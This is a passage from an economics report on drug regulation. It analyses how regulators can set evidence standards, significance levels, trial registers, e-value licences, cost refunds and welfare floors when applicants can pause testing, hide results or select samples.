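McClellan's supplement shows that a regulator can maintain the falling standard without committing to it in advance if the applicant can pause testing at no cost and resume later. As with a fixed standard, the regulator approves if the applicant stops testing at the agreed level of evidence, because it expects no more evidence, and waits if the applicant stops sooner.

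The ability to pause is essential. The 2017 draft compares it with two cases where quitting is final and both sides respond only to the current belief. If the regulator cannot approve a product after the applicant quits, the outcome is the fixed, strict standard of Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment regime. If the regulator can still approve it, the applicant stops at the break-even belief and the regulator gains nothing from the tests.

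Even with pauses, the falling standard is only one possible outcome. In the draft, other equilibria have lower initial standards, which the applicant prefers. Both sides have to expect the same schedule and remember the lowest belief so far.

The results with private information are less robust. An optimistic applicant that reports honestly and falls to the failure limit faces a standard the regulator considers too high, and a pessimistic applicant may win approval below the break-even belief. Once the applicant has chosen its rule, the regulator would like to change both terms. McClellan says this part of his model requires the regulator to be bound by that rule.

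### Second trials, Alzheimer's drugs and the FDA's fast track

McClellan's analysis applies most directly to the second trial that companies often run after a failed one. The FDA may approve the drug if the later trial succeeds. If each trial has to meet the same criterion, the overall standard falls after a failure, because the second trial starts from a lower belief that the drug works. In the earlier example of a pivotal trial, a belief of 0.30 rises to 0.93 if the drug passes its first trial, but only to 0.74 if it fails once and then passes. This calculation assumes that the regulator counts the failed trial, which it cannot do if the company hides it.

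Lower standards are only one explanation for second trials. A company may also repeat a trial because the first tested the wrong dose or enrolled the wrong patients, in which case the failure is weaker evidence against the drug than the model assumes.

The Alzheimer's case is similar, but it concerns a whole field. McClellan interprets the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop a trial criterion as lowering the standard to keep companies from giving up. His main model has only one drug, so it does not quite cover this case. An earlier version of the paper had two applicants in sequence, whose products tended to be good or bad together. If the first failed and prospects were poor enough, the regulator set a lower standard for the second.

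After the 2018 change, the FDA gave accelerated approval to two drugs that lower amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to *Design and Conduct of Trials in Alzheimer's Disease*, these approvals came after nearly two decades of negative studies. But drug development takes many years, so they are weak evidence that the change encouraged new trials.

McClellan compares his fast track with two FDA programmes for serious conditions. The Fast Track designation is meant to speed up drugs that could address an unmet medical need, and the FDA can remove the designation if trial results no longer suggest that the drug will do so. Accelerated Approval, which dates from 1992, lets a drug onto the market on preliminary evidence, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if a later trial fails to confirm the benefit. Both programmes combine easier terms with the threat of removal,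 as McClellan's model implies they should. He suggests extending similar programmes to less serious conditions.

Fast Track and accelerated approval resemble McClellan's model only qualitatively. A drug qualifies for these programs largely because it treats a serious disease that lacks good treatments, whereas the model's applicant qualifies by claiming good prospects. A drug that loses its Fast Track designation returns to the ordinary process, while the model's regulator raises the standard specifically to deter false claims. A drug with accelerated approval is already on sale when its confirmatory trial fails, which cannot happen in the model.

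*Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason for leniency. It models a regulator that can promise to accept a weaker final result than it would want once the trial was over. The company has private information about the cost of the trial but not about the quality of the drug. In the paper's calibrated example, drugs with lower expected value get a lower final standard, sometimes below the break-even point, because the company would otherwise not run the confirmatory trial. Promising drugs that are cheap to test get no leniency. The regulator sets the standard once, before the trial, because a late-stage trial usually reveals its results all at once. This is a fair objection to applying McClellan's gradually falling standard to Phase 3, although the standard could still fall between one trial and the next.

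Xu and colleagues stress that leniency always does society some harm, because it lets more ineffective drugs through. A lower bar after failure has two further drawbacks that McClellan's model leaves out. The applicant in the model can only continue or stop, but a real company also designs its trials, and it may take less care over the first one if failure leads to easier terms. The model's users also know how strong the evidence was, whereas a doctor who looks only at whether the FDA has approved a drug does not. In the example, that doctor could not tell a drug approved at 0.94 from one approved at 0.70, though the second is five times as likely to be bad.

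## What if the applicant can hide test results?

The falling standard, like the arrangements before it, works only if the regulator can trust the record of the tests. When the applicant tests in private, Henry and Ottaviani's conclusions hold only if the applicant can prove its results and the regulator can see how long the testing lasted.

The duration of testing matters because the regulator can use it to work out whether any results are missing. Suppose the regulator knows that a company tested 100 patients but shows results for only 80. The regulator can assume that the other 20 did badly, so the company gains nothing by hiding them. Economists call this reasoning *unravelling*. It fails if the regulator does not know how many patients the company tested.

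### One success out of how many?

Suppose a company runs several independent trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of favouring the drug by luck. The chance that at least one of n trials does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23 percent for 5 trials and 64 percent for 20. If the company reports only a favourable trial, the regulator may think the result had only a 5 percent chance of occurring by luck.

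A regulator can correct for hidden results if it can work out how many trials the company was willing to run. Suppose the regulator's belief that the drug is good starts at 0.3, and a good drug passes each trial 80 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent. If the company would have run only one trial, a pass raises the belief to 0.87. If it would have run up to five and stopped at the first pass, a good drug almost always gets a pass and a bad one gets it 23 percent of the time. A pass then raises the belief to only 0.65, or to 0.40 if the company would have run up to 20 trials. A regulator that breaks even on approval at a belief of 0.6 should reject a single reported pass from any company that would have run more than six trials.

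The number of trials a company runs depends on their cost. After each failure, the company becomes less confident in its product and the next trial is less likely to succeed, but the chance of success never drops below 5 percent. The table, calculated for this report, shows how long a company would keep testing if one pass were enough for approval.

| Cost of a trial, as a share of the value of approval | Trials before giving up | Bad drugs that get a pass | Belief after a reported pass |
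|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% to 27.5% | 1 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 6.4% to 11.2% | 2 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 5.3% to 6.4% | 3 | 14% | 0.75 |
| below 5% | no limit | 100% | 0.30 |

When a trial costs less than a twentieth of what approval is worth, the company keeps running trials until one passes, whatever the drug's quality. A pass is then no evidence that the drug is good, so the regulator ignores it, and the company has no reason to run even the first trial. A company with a good drug also loses its chance at approval, even if it would have run a single honest trial, because it cannot prove that it ran only one. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, so this happens once approval is worth more than about $600 million to $3 billion.

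### Asking for more successes

The regulator can require more than one favourable result. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each test is correct with the same probability. The applicant pays for each test, decides after every result whether to run another, and chooses which results to show the regulator. It cannot invent results or prove that it did not run a particular test.

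An applicant with a bad product could eventually collect enough favourable results if it kept testing. But it would need more tests than an applicant with a good product, and it would be more likely to get discouraged and stop. A full set of favourable results shows that the applicant did not give up, which is evidence that the product is good.

If an applicant would keep testing until it had the required passes even when certain that its product was bad, those passes prove nothing. In the drug example, a bad drug needs 20 trials on average for each pass, so five passes take 100 trials on average. If approval is worth as much as 100 trials cost, five passes are not enough, and the regulator has to ask for at least six. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that the evidence needed rises with the value of approval and falls with the cost of a test. They use this to explain why a small environmental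 group can be more persuasive than a big firm that presents exactly the same evidence.

In one example, a test is right seven times out of eight and approval is worth about four times the cost of a test. If the regulator requires one favourable result, the applicant tests once and stops. The regulator approves half of all products, and 87.5 percent of those are good. If the regulator requires two favourable results, the applicant gives up if the first test fails, or if a success is followed by two failures. The regulator then approves 44.5 percent of products, and 96.7 percent of those are good. In both cases one in eight rejected products is good, so the regulator is better off requiring two results. The applicant prefers the lower requirement, and either requirement can persist if both sides expect it.

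If tests are free, no number of favourable results is persuasive. When testing is public, by contrast, free tests and a patient regulator lead to the truth. An applicant who can hide results could also learn the truth, but could not convince anyone of it.

Persuasion can also fail because the regulator can examine only a limited number of results. If approval is valuable enough to the applicant, the regulator needs more favourable results to be convinced than it can examine. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest restricting which kinds of evidence count, since this makes each favourable result harder to get. A drug agency that accepts only large trials of an approved design does something similar.

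*The Whole Truth?* (Janssen, 2018) studies an applicant that already knows how good its product is. When it can hide failures, only the cost of collecting successes keeps poor products away. If tests become cheaper, the regulator asks for more successes and the total cost stays about the same. Hiding failures raises total welfare if the product is close to break-even before testing, because the regulator then asks for little evidence and approves more often, and approved products are no worse on average. If the product starts far below break-even, the additional testing costs more than the extra approvals are worth.

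### When secrecy produces better evidence

Being able to test in private may hurt the applicant itself. In Henry (2009), *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, a company decides once how much research to do, and the regulator cannot see the amount. The company does more research than it would in public and discloses everything.

Suppose the regulator expects the company to test 50 patients. The company could secretly test 60 and report the best 50, and the report would look complete. The regulator foresees this and expects a larger number. The company has no reason to test extra patients only when the expected number is so high that testing one more would cost more than the company would gain from having another result to choose from. At that point it gains nothing by hiding results, because the regulator would notice that some were missing.

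The regulator gets more evidence at the company's expense. Henry shows that the extra research can benefit society as a whole, in which case a law forcing companies to disclose all their results can lower welfare. He also identifies cases in which the company does withhold evidence, and the argument for such a law is stronger in those cases.

Henry's result depends on the company choosing the amount of research in advance. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the company decides after each test whether to run another, so the regulator can predict its plan but not the number of tests it ran. Henry's model therefore suits one large trial whose size the company fixes at the start, while Felgenhauer and Schulte's suits a series of trials.

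Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, also let the applicant design each test. They find that the applicant succeeds less often and the regulator gets better information when testing is private than when it is public. According to Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, the applicant runs only one test in either case, but chooses a more informative one in private so that the regulator can believe the applicant would not have tried again after a failure.

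A calculation for this report shows how this can work. In the earlier example, with a starting belief of 0.3 and a break-even belief of 0.6, the best public test wins approval 50 percent of the time. If the applicant could test in private, it would repeat this test after a failure. If a test costs 5 percent of the value of approval, the regulator can trust only a test that passes at most 5 percent of bad products, because a failed test is then not worth repeating. The chance of approval falls to 33.5 percent, and the share of bad products among those approved falls from 40 to about 10 percent. If approval becomes more valuable, the test has to be stricter. This agrees with Felgenhauer and Loerke's finding that higher stakes lead to better decisions. But when the applicant cannot improve its tests, higher stakes make each favourable result less convincing.

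A regulator that wants less testing can also gain from misreporting. Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft lets the applicant misreport its results, at the risk of a penalty that grows with the size of the lie if the product turns out to be bad. The applicant always exaggerates, but the regulator knows by how much and corrects for it. The expected penalty makes approval less attractive, so the applicant gives up sooner on unpromising products, as the regulator in that version wants. The best penalty is therefore mild enough to allow some lying. Giving up sooner would be a drawback for a regulator that wants applicants to persist after bad results.

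### When the regulator is better off not looking

In Henry's model, the regulator gains because the applicant has to prove that it is hiding nothing. Herresthal finds that a regulator can gain even when the applicant does hide results.

In this model, a product is already on sale and the regulator has to decide whether to withdraw it. Neither the company nor the regulator wants an unsafe product on the market, but the regulator has a higher safety standard. Testing is free until a deadline. A test may prove the product safe or unsafe at a random time, and proof of safety tends to arrive sooner. The longer testing continues without proof either way, the less likely it seems that the product is safe.

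This example applies Herresthal's formulas to numbers chosen for this report. The belief that the product is safe starts at 0.8. The regulator wants to withdraw the product if that belief falls below 0.7, while the company would keep selling it until the belief falls to 0.3. Proof arrives at a rate of one per year if the product is safe and one every two years if it is not. The deadline is two years away.

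If the regulator can see the tests, the company stops after about 13 months without news, when the belief has fallen to 0.7. Continuing would probably push the belief below the regulator's standard while the company still wanted to sell. By then testing has exposed 42 percent of unsafe products. If the regulator cannot see the tests, the company continues for the full two years, which exposes 63 percent, and reports only proof that the product is unsafe. The regulator takes silence to mean that the company found no such proof, and that is enough for it to leave the product on sale. No safe product is withdrawn in either case, so both sides are better off with hidden tests.

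The comparison reverses if the company's standard is closer to the regulator's. If the company would sell only at a belief of 0.55 or higher, it would test for the full two years even if the results were public. Hidden testing then gives the regulator no extra evidence and lets the company keep selling a product that the regulator would have withdrawn. Herresthal concludes that a public register of trials helps regulators when the conflict of interest is small but can harm everyone when it is large.

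The regulator does best by inspecting the company's results only some of the time. In the example, it could commit to inspecting them with a probability of about 24 percent, which is just low enough for the company to keep testing. It would then remove 72 percent of unsafe products from the market, along with 3 percent of safe ones.

This argument does not apply to an applicant that wants approval whether or not its product is good. Herresthal notes that such an applicant and its regulator get the same payoffs from hidden and public testing. So there is a gain from hidden testing only if the company would voluntarily withdraw a dangerous product, for example because it fears lawsuits, and the regulator treats silence as mildly good news. In another equilibrium, the regulator treats silence as a reason to withdraw the product, and secrecy changes nothing.

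### Choosing the patients

A company can also mislead by choosing whom to test. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with one of the highest results from a larger pool. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of a company that treats the healthiest patients instead of random ones. If the regulator knows about the selection, the selected sample can be more informative than the random one.

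Suppose each patient's result equals the drug's true effect plus normally distributed noise, and the company reports only the best of ten results. On average, this result exceeds the true effect by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise, which the regulator can subtract. The corrected result has only 34 percent of the variance of a random patient's result, because the best of ten normal draws is fairly predictable.

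Whether selection helps depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise has a long upper tail, as in an exponential distribution, the best of ten results has 55 percent more variance than a randomly chosen one, and selection hurts. Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition in terms of the reverse hazard rate, which is the density at a value divided by the probability of a result no higher than that value. Selection always helps if this rate is log-supermodular, meaning roughly that its logarithm rises faster with the result when the true effect is larger, and always hurts in the opposite case. In either case, the regulator has to know how strongly the company selected.

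In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2018) tested a simple version of this problem in a Montreal laboratory. A treatment works in each of two locations with probability one half, and a researcher runs a trial in one of them. The evaluator sees the result but not the location, and accepts the treatment if its expected average effect exceeds a cost.

If the trial location is random, the expected effect is 0.75 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. Now suppose the researcher first learns the effect in one location privately, then runs the trial there if the treatment works and in the other location if it doesn't. Successes become more common but less convincing, with an expected effect of 0.67, while a failure now means that the treatment works in neither place. An evaluator with a cost of 0.10 gains from this manipulation because a failure is now conclusive, and one with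 a cost of 0.40 gains because successes are more common. An evaluator with a cost of 0.70 loses because a success no longer justifies approval.

Participants in the researcher's role followed the predicted strategy 84 percent of the time. Evaluators were less consistent. With a cost of 0.70, they should have accepted every success from a random location and none from a chosen one, but they accepted 54 and 44 percent. The researchers therefore gained from manipulation when in theory they should have lost. A regulator with statisticians should do better than these participants, but the experiment suggests that readers of published trials may discount the results too little.

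*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) also reports a laboratory experiment, in which an informed sender chooses which verifiable evidence to disclose from a larger pool. The design separates the effect of choosing the best pieces from the effect of withholding others. Behaviour matched the theory's main qualitative predictions.

### What registration changes

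Requiring companies to register each trial before it begins gives the regulator the missing information about how much testing took place. According to Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft, a 1997 law created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and a 2007 law extended it to more trials and more details and required companies to report results.

In the drug example, a single reported pass from a company willing to run up to five trials raises the regulator's belief from 0.3 to 0.65. If the register shows that the company ran five trials and only one succeeded, the belief falls to 0.01. The regulator can infer the four failures from the missing reports, even if the company doesn't publish them. This inference is less certain in practice, because a trial may also stop when it cannot recruit enough patients.

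Registration also makes a company more likely to give up after a failure. In the example, one failure followed by one pass leaves the belief at 0.59, just short of break-even, so a company with registered trials needs two passes after a failure, whereas a company with hidden trials needs one. Herresthal reports a similar result by Dahm, González and Porteiro, who find that a compulsory register with voluntary reporting of results achieves full transparency but discourages research. In later work they find that imperfect enforcement of disclosure can be best, because strict monitoring may stop some companies from testing at all.

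Enforcement of the 2007 law was weak at first. HEC Paris reports that no company was fined or sanctioned in the first seven years after disclosure became mandatory, and describes compliance as effectively voluntary. Even so, Hsu, Lee and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies suspended more drug projects after the law and started fewer new ones. They attribute this mainly to companies learning from their competitors' failures. The models above have only one applicant, so they leave out this effect. Such learning may save money on projects that would have failed, but it may also stop some that would have succeeded.

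The FDA probably needs a register less than doctors do. Henry and Ottaviani note that the application introduced in 1938 already had to include "all clinical investigations". Doctors who read journals have no right to the full record.

### What registration leaves open

Degan and colleagues describe three ways to manipulate a trial: choosing unrepresentative patients, assigning patients unevenly to treatment and control, and reporting selectively. Registration mainly addresses selective reporting. A company that has learned from earlier work which patients its drug works best in can register a trial in that population, run it honestly and report everything. The regulator sees which patients the company chose but not what the company knew when it chose them.

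The applicant's choice of comparator raises a similar problem. A new drug may look better against a placebo, or against a low dose of a rival, than against the best existing treatment. Even if the applicant reports such a trial honestly, the result doesn't show whether the new drug is better than the best existing one, which is what patients care about.

The choice of endpoint, the outcome by which a trial judges the drug, raises the same problem as repeated trials. A company that measures 20 independent outcomes for a useless drug has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one favourable result at the 5 percent level. The cost of testing offers almost no protection here, because another analysis of the same data costs almost nothing, whereas another trial may cost tens of millions of dollars. Felgenhauer and Schulte's model implies that favourable results from free tests should persuade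 nobody. A register therefore has to record the main endpoint and the planned analysis as well as the trial's existence, and show any later changes. Otherwise a company could register one trial and still choose among 20 results after seeing the data.

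## How do significance levels, welfare floors and subsidies change what is tested?

In the last section's table, a company kept running trials of a useless drug whenever a trial cost less than the value of a 5 percent chance of approval. The same comparison determines whether a company that hides nothing runs even one trial, so a regulator that sets the chance of a false approval also influences which products companies test.

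### The significance level as a price of entry

The *significance level*, α, is the chance that a useless product passes the test. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless. The trial costs C and approval brings a profit of R, so the company expects to earn αR − C. It stays away if

α ≤ C/R

If a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring $1 billion in profit, 5 percent is the highest significance level that deters a company from testing a drug it knows is ineffective. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, trace this bound to a 2016 paper by Aleksey Tetenov.

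*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, by Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, shows how the significance level affects which drugs companies test. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and useless drugs pass it 5 percent of the time and effective ones 80 percent. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If there are 20 useless drugs for each effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs are then useless under the same test. A level of 0.5 percent would make testing useless drugs unprofitable again.

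Bates and colleagues apply the bound to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming a Phase 3 cost of $50 million. If two trials must both succeed, a useless drug has a 0.0625 percent chance of approval, and bluffing is profitable only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one trial must succeed at a stricter level of 0.5 percent, the threshold is $10 billion. If one success out of two is enough, as with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, it is about $1 billion. They chose a low trial cost because a bluffing company would run the cheapest trial it could. Tetenov concluded that a level of up to 15 percent would deter bluffing for an average drug.

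The FDA's new default of one trial at the usual 2.5 percent falls between these cases. With Prasad and Makary's trial costs of $30 million to $150 million, bluffing is profitable once approval is worth more than $1.2 billion to $6 billion. Under the two-trial rule, a bluffing company would stop after failing the first trial, so it would pay for only 1.025 trials on average, and bluffing would be profitable only if approval were worth more than $49 billion to $246 billion. These calculations, made for this report, leave out the confirmatory evidence that the FDA still wants alongside a single trial. They also leave out the other deterrents that Bates and colleagues list, such as lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence.

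### What a company reveals by running a trial

A significance level equal to C/R deters only companies that are certain their drug is useless, and few are. A company that sees a 1% chance that its drug works would still enter.

Shi and colleagues work out what the regulator can infer when a company chooses to pay for a trial. Suppose the trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a good drug passes 80 percent of the time and a bad one 2.5 percent. To break even, the company needs an overall chance of passing of at least 5 percent, so it must start out believing that the drug has at least a 3.2 percent chance of being good. If it pays for the trial, the regulator can infer that the company's belief is at least that high.

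This lower limit on the belief puts an upper limit on the share of approvals that are false:

share of false approvals ≤ (αR/C) × (wR − C)/((w − α)R)

Here w is the chance that a good product passes. The second factor is less than 1 whenever α is below C/R, the level that deters a firm certain that its product is bad, so the limit is a little lower than α divided by C/R. In the example the limit is 0.5 × 0.97, or 48 percent. When α equals C/R, the limit is 100 percent and the regulator learns nothing. A regulator that breaks even when it believes a product has a 0.6 chance of being good can tolerate at most 40 percent false approvals. By this report's calculation, it would need a level of about 2.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

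The formula gives the exact share of approvals that are false for a company that is only just willing to enter. Most companies that enter have better prospects, so the true share is usually lower, but it can change abruptly. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, approval is worth only 2.5 times the cost of the trial. One company in ten puts the probability that its product is good at 0.7, and the rest put it at 0.2. The confident companies start running trials when the significance level reaches about 16 percent, and the others start at about 32 percent. When the others enter, the share of approvals that are false jumps from 16 to 58 percent, as calculated for this report. A regulator that raised the significance level in small steps would therefore see little change until many weaker products arrived at once.

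The bound C/R also assumes that companies are indifferent to risk. Shi and colleagues extend the analysis to companies that dislike risk and are unsure what approval will earn them. Suppose a company's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its wealth, a common way to model caution. A company with $100 million facing a $50 million trial would bluff for a $1 billion prize only if the significance level were above 23 percent. For a company with $10 billion facing the same trial and prize, the threshold would be 5.2 percent. A level strict enough to deter a large company therefore also deters a small one, but it may keep small companies from testing good drugs.

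*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Hossain et al., 2025) also studies which test the regulator should choose when false rejections matter as well as false approvals.

### Evidence that allows for early stopping

These bounds assume one trial of a fixed size. If a company can check its results after every patient and stop when it likes, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level no longer limits false approvals to 5 percent. Even if the drug is useless, the data will eventually cross the threshold by chance, and the company can stop there.

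An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that avoids this problem. It is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. The likelihood ratios in this report's first example are e-values. A pass had a ratio of 32 and a failure 0.205, and a bad drug passes 2.5 percent of the time, so the average ratio for a bad drug is 0.025 × 32 + 0.975 × 0.205 = 1.

An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the product works. If the product is bad, she cannot make a profit on average, whatever rule she uses to decide when to leave. In the same way, the e-values of successive trials can be multiplied, and for a bad product the total still averages at most 1 whenever the company stops. A result Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the chance of this total ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. A regulator that approves at 20 therefore approves at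 most 5 percent of bad products, however long the company continues testing.

This protection requires stronger evidence for approval. With error rates of 2.5 and 20 percent, Wald's test approves when the evidence reaches 32, while the e-value rule waits until 40. Wald's test can approve sooner because it rejects the product if the evidence falls to a lower limit, whereas the e-value rule lets the company recover from any run of bad results. Adusumilli (2023), in *Optimal Tests Following Sequential Experiments*, makes the general point that a test valid at every stopping time detects fewer good products than a test tied to a plan registered in advance.

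E-values do not protect the regulator from hidden results. If a company runs two trials of a useless drug and reports only the better one, the reported e-value averages 1.78 instead of 1, so the regulator still needs a register of trials.

### Paying in proportion to the evidence

An e-value averages at most 1 for a useless drug, so a regulator can use it to limit what a company earns. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates and colleagues describe a licence that lets the company earn up to the cost of its trial multiplied by the e-value. After a $50 million trial, the company could earn up to $1.6 billion if the drug passed and about $10 million if it failed. A useless drug could earn $50 million on average, which only covers the trial. Bates and colleagues prove that only licences of this form give useless products no expected profit. Ramdas and Wang's textbook *Hypothesis testing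 with e-values* (2024) uses the same arrangement to show how a regulator can discourage companies that know their drug is a placebo.

The regulator does not need to know what the drug could earn, because the company may choose any valid e-value before the trial and will pick the one that suits its market. A company that spends $50 million on testing and can earn at most $1 billion will choose an all-or-nothing licence, equivalent to an ordinary test at the 5 percent level. If it could earn $10 billion, it would choose a test at 0.5 percent. Each company sets its level at C/R, the cost of testing divided by the most it can earn, because a looser test would give it a licence that caps its earnings below R.

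*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to companies that may stop testing at any time. If the company is paid once, at the end, the contract deters useless products only if the payment is at most the entry cost times an accumulated e-value. The paper also considers payments along the way, such as permission to sell to a small group of patients first. The regulator promises a reward r the first time the evidence reaches a level a. A useless product reaches that level with probability at most 1/a, so the promise costs at most r/a on average. The rewards are safe if these bounds add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of $50 million, the regulator could offer $500 million at a level of 20 and another $1 billion at 40, since each promise costs at most $25 million on average.

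The company keeps these rewards even if later results are bad, which makes them expensive to offer. Under one simple schedule from the paper, a company whose evidence peaks at 40 receives 5.3 times its entry cost. If it were paid only at the end, it could receive 40 times that cost, but it would lose most of that reward if the evidence fell before then.

Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays to enter but not for further testing. A cost for each further patient would make bluffing even less attractive, but it would also lead companies with good products to quit sooner, which is the problem Henry and Ottaviani's regulator has to manage. The licence also requires the regulator to limit what companies earn from an approved drug, which the FDA has no power to do.

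### Refunding part of the cost

A strict rule can also deter companies with good products that are expensive to test. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, by Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (May 2026), keeps the e-value rule and adds a subsidy. Before each trial, the company chooses how many patients to enrol, and it pays for them. Everybody sees how many recover, and the regulator multiplies the accumulated evidence by the new e-value. It approves the drug once the result reaches 1/κ, where κ is the highest chance of a false approval it will tolerate. If the drug is approved, the regulator refunds a fixed share of the company's total testing costs.

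The e-value in the paper compares the recovery rate with a benchmark. If the benchmark is 50 percent, each recovery adds 0.38 to the logarithm of the evidence and each failure to recover subtracts 0.62. With κ = 0.05 the total must reach 3.0, which takes 128 recoveries in a trial of 200 patients. A drug that cures between 50 and 62 percent of patients is better than the benchmark, but its total falls on average, so it may never win approval, even in a very large trial. A company that expected such a modest improvement would have little reason to test the drug. The paper suggests a different e-value, an average over many possible recovery rates, which would eventually reach the threshold for such drugs.

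To choose the refund, the regulator has to predict how the company will respond. The company plans backwards from its last permitted trial, deciding at each point whether another trial is worth the money. A slightly larger refund usually leaves this plan unchanged, so the regulator pays more for no benefit, but at certain values the company switches to a different plan. The best refund is therefore always the smallest one that produces a given plan. To find these values, the paper's algorithm solves the company's problem at two refunds and calculates the refund at which the two plans would be equally profitable. If a third plan is more profitable at that refund, the algorithm splits the range there and repeats the search in each part.

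In the paper's antibiotic simulation, approval is worth $240 million to the company and $2 billion to society. The company may run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each, and each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient. The company initially considers every cure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The true rate is 65 percent.

The best refund is 10.8 percent of the company's costs, or about $6.7 million for a drug approved after one full trial. Compared with no refund, it raises social utility by about 5.5 percent and reduces the chance that the company quits by about 22 percent. The paper's headline gain of over 35 percent is relative to a single trial of up to 800 patients that also has its own best refund. Relative to a single trial without a refund, the gain is 50 to 60 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from testing in stages.

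These gains are for a drug that works. Social utility in the simulation is the benefit of approval minus the refund, so more testing of this drug nearly always appears beneficial. Under this definition, approving a useless drug would also count as a gain.

The refund does little to encourage bluffers. A company with a useless antibiotic would have at most a 5 percent chance of winning approval worth $240 million, so it could expect at most $12 million, while its first trial would cost at least $49 million. Even if the regulator refunded the whole cost, the company would not start testing, because it would seldom collect the refund. A grant paid before the trial would tempt bluffers more, but it would also help small companies that cannot raise the money to start.

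### A floor on expected welfare

A subsidy or a significance level based on C/R requires the regulator to know what trials cost, and companies have reason to exaggerate them. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose a rule that doesn't need this information. Before the trial, the company submits a complete design, including when the trial will stop. The regulator calculates the welfare it expects from that design, averaged over the trial's possible results, and accepts any design that reaches a fixed minimum. The company can choose the cheapest or most profitable design that meets this minimum.

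Without the welfare floor, the company would stop testing as soon as the estimated effect became barely positive, as it would under applicant authority. The floor requires the company to produce evidence that has some value to patients, but lets it choose how.

In this model, a drug can be better or worse than the existing treatment by any amount, and the company and the regulator start with the same bell-shaped belief about its effect. They also agree that patients should be divided between the two treatments in proportion to how much outcomes vary under each, because this gives the most precise estimate for the money. If results vary twice as much under the new drug, it gets twice as many patients.

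The company and the regulator have different interests in when testing stops. The company stops and wins approval if the estimated effect rises to an upper limit, and gives up if it falls to a lower one. Both limits move towards zero as the company tests more patients. The upper limit is closer to zero than the lower one because the company earns something from approval regardless of how well the drug works. After a certain number of patients, the upper limit reaches zero, and any positive estimate is enough for approval.

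Adusumilli and Vemulapati give two reasons for such leniency. If the estimate is still close to zero after many patients, the true effect is probably small, so a mistake would do little harm. A low limit at the end also gives the company a reason to keep testing. McClellan's standard also falls, but it depends on the lowest belief so far rather than on the number of patients tested.

In a numerical example, the minimum welfare is what a typical Phase 3 trial of 300 patients, at $41,000 each, would produce. The best design reaches that minimum with about 156 patients on average, 48 percent fewer, which saves the company nearly $6 million. About 86 percent of simulated trials end before the 300th patient. The upper limit reaches zero at about 530 patients.

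The regulator could keep the saving for patients by raising the minimum until the average trial again had 300 patients, but welfare would rise by only 3.2 percent. The gain is small because, given the starting belief, the conventional trial already comes close to the highest possible welfare. By a calculation for this report, welfare would be 1.24 in the paper's units if the regulator knew every drug's true effect, and the conventional trial achieves 1.19, or 95 percent of that. Nearly all the benefit of better designs therefore goes to companies.

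The example also assumes that the company and the regulator disagree much less than in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where the company's gain does not depend on quality. Adusumilli and Vemulapati start from an estimate that approval is worth $802 million to a company, and assume that only $46 million of this does not depend on how well the drug works. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the $46 million directly, but halving or doubling it hardly changes the limits.

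### What the regulator has to know

| Rule | The regulator must know | It need not know | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance level of at most C/R | Trial cost and profit from approval | The company's belief | Companies with weak but not hopeless products still enter |
| Profit licence based on e-values | Trial cost | The company's belief and the size of its market | The regulator cannot limit profits |
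| Refund on approval | Trial cost, profit from approval and the likely range of company beliefs | The exact belief of each company | The profit estimate is wrong, or the drug is only slightly better than the benchmark |
| Welfare floor | A starting belief about the drug's effect | Costs and profits | The starting belief is too optimistic |

A company can gain under the first three rules by exaggerating its costs. Claiming twice the true cost would double the significance level, the licence or the refund. A regulator could audit the bills, although costs shared across several drugs would be harder to check.

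With a welfare floor, the evidence a company has to provide depends on the regulator's starting belief about its drug. In the numerical example, the average drug is no better than the existing treatment. Suppose instead that a company persuaded the regulator that its drug's average effect was positive by 0.38 times the spread of the starting belief. If welfare counts only the effects of approved drugs, approving this one without a trial would reach the floor. The authors suggest setting the floor at what a conventional trial would achieve under the same starting belief. This avoids the worst of the problem, but an optimistic belief still reduces the evidence required.

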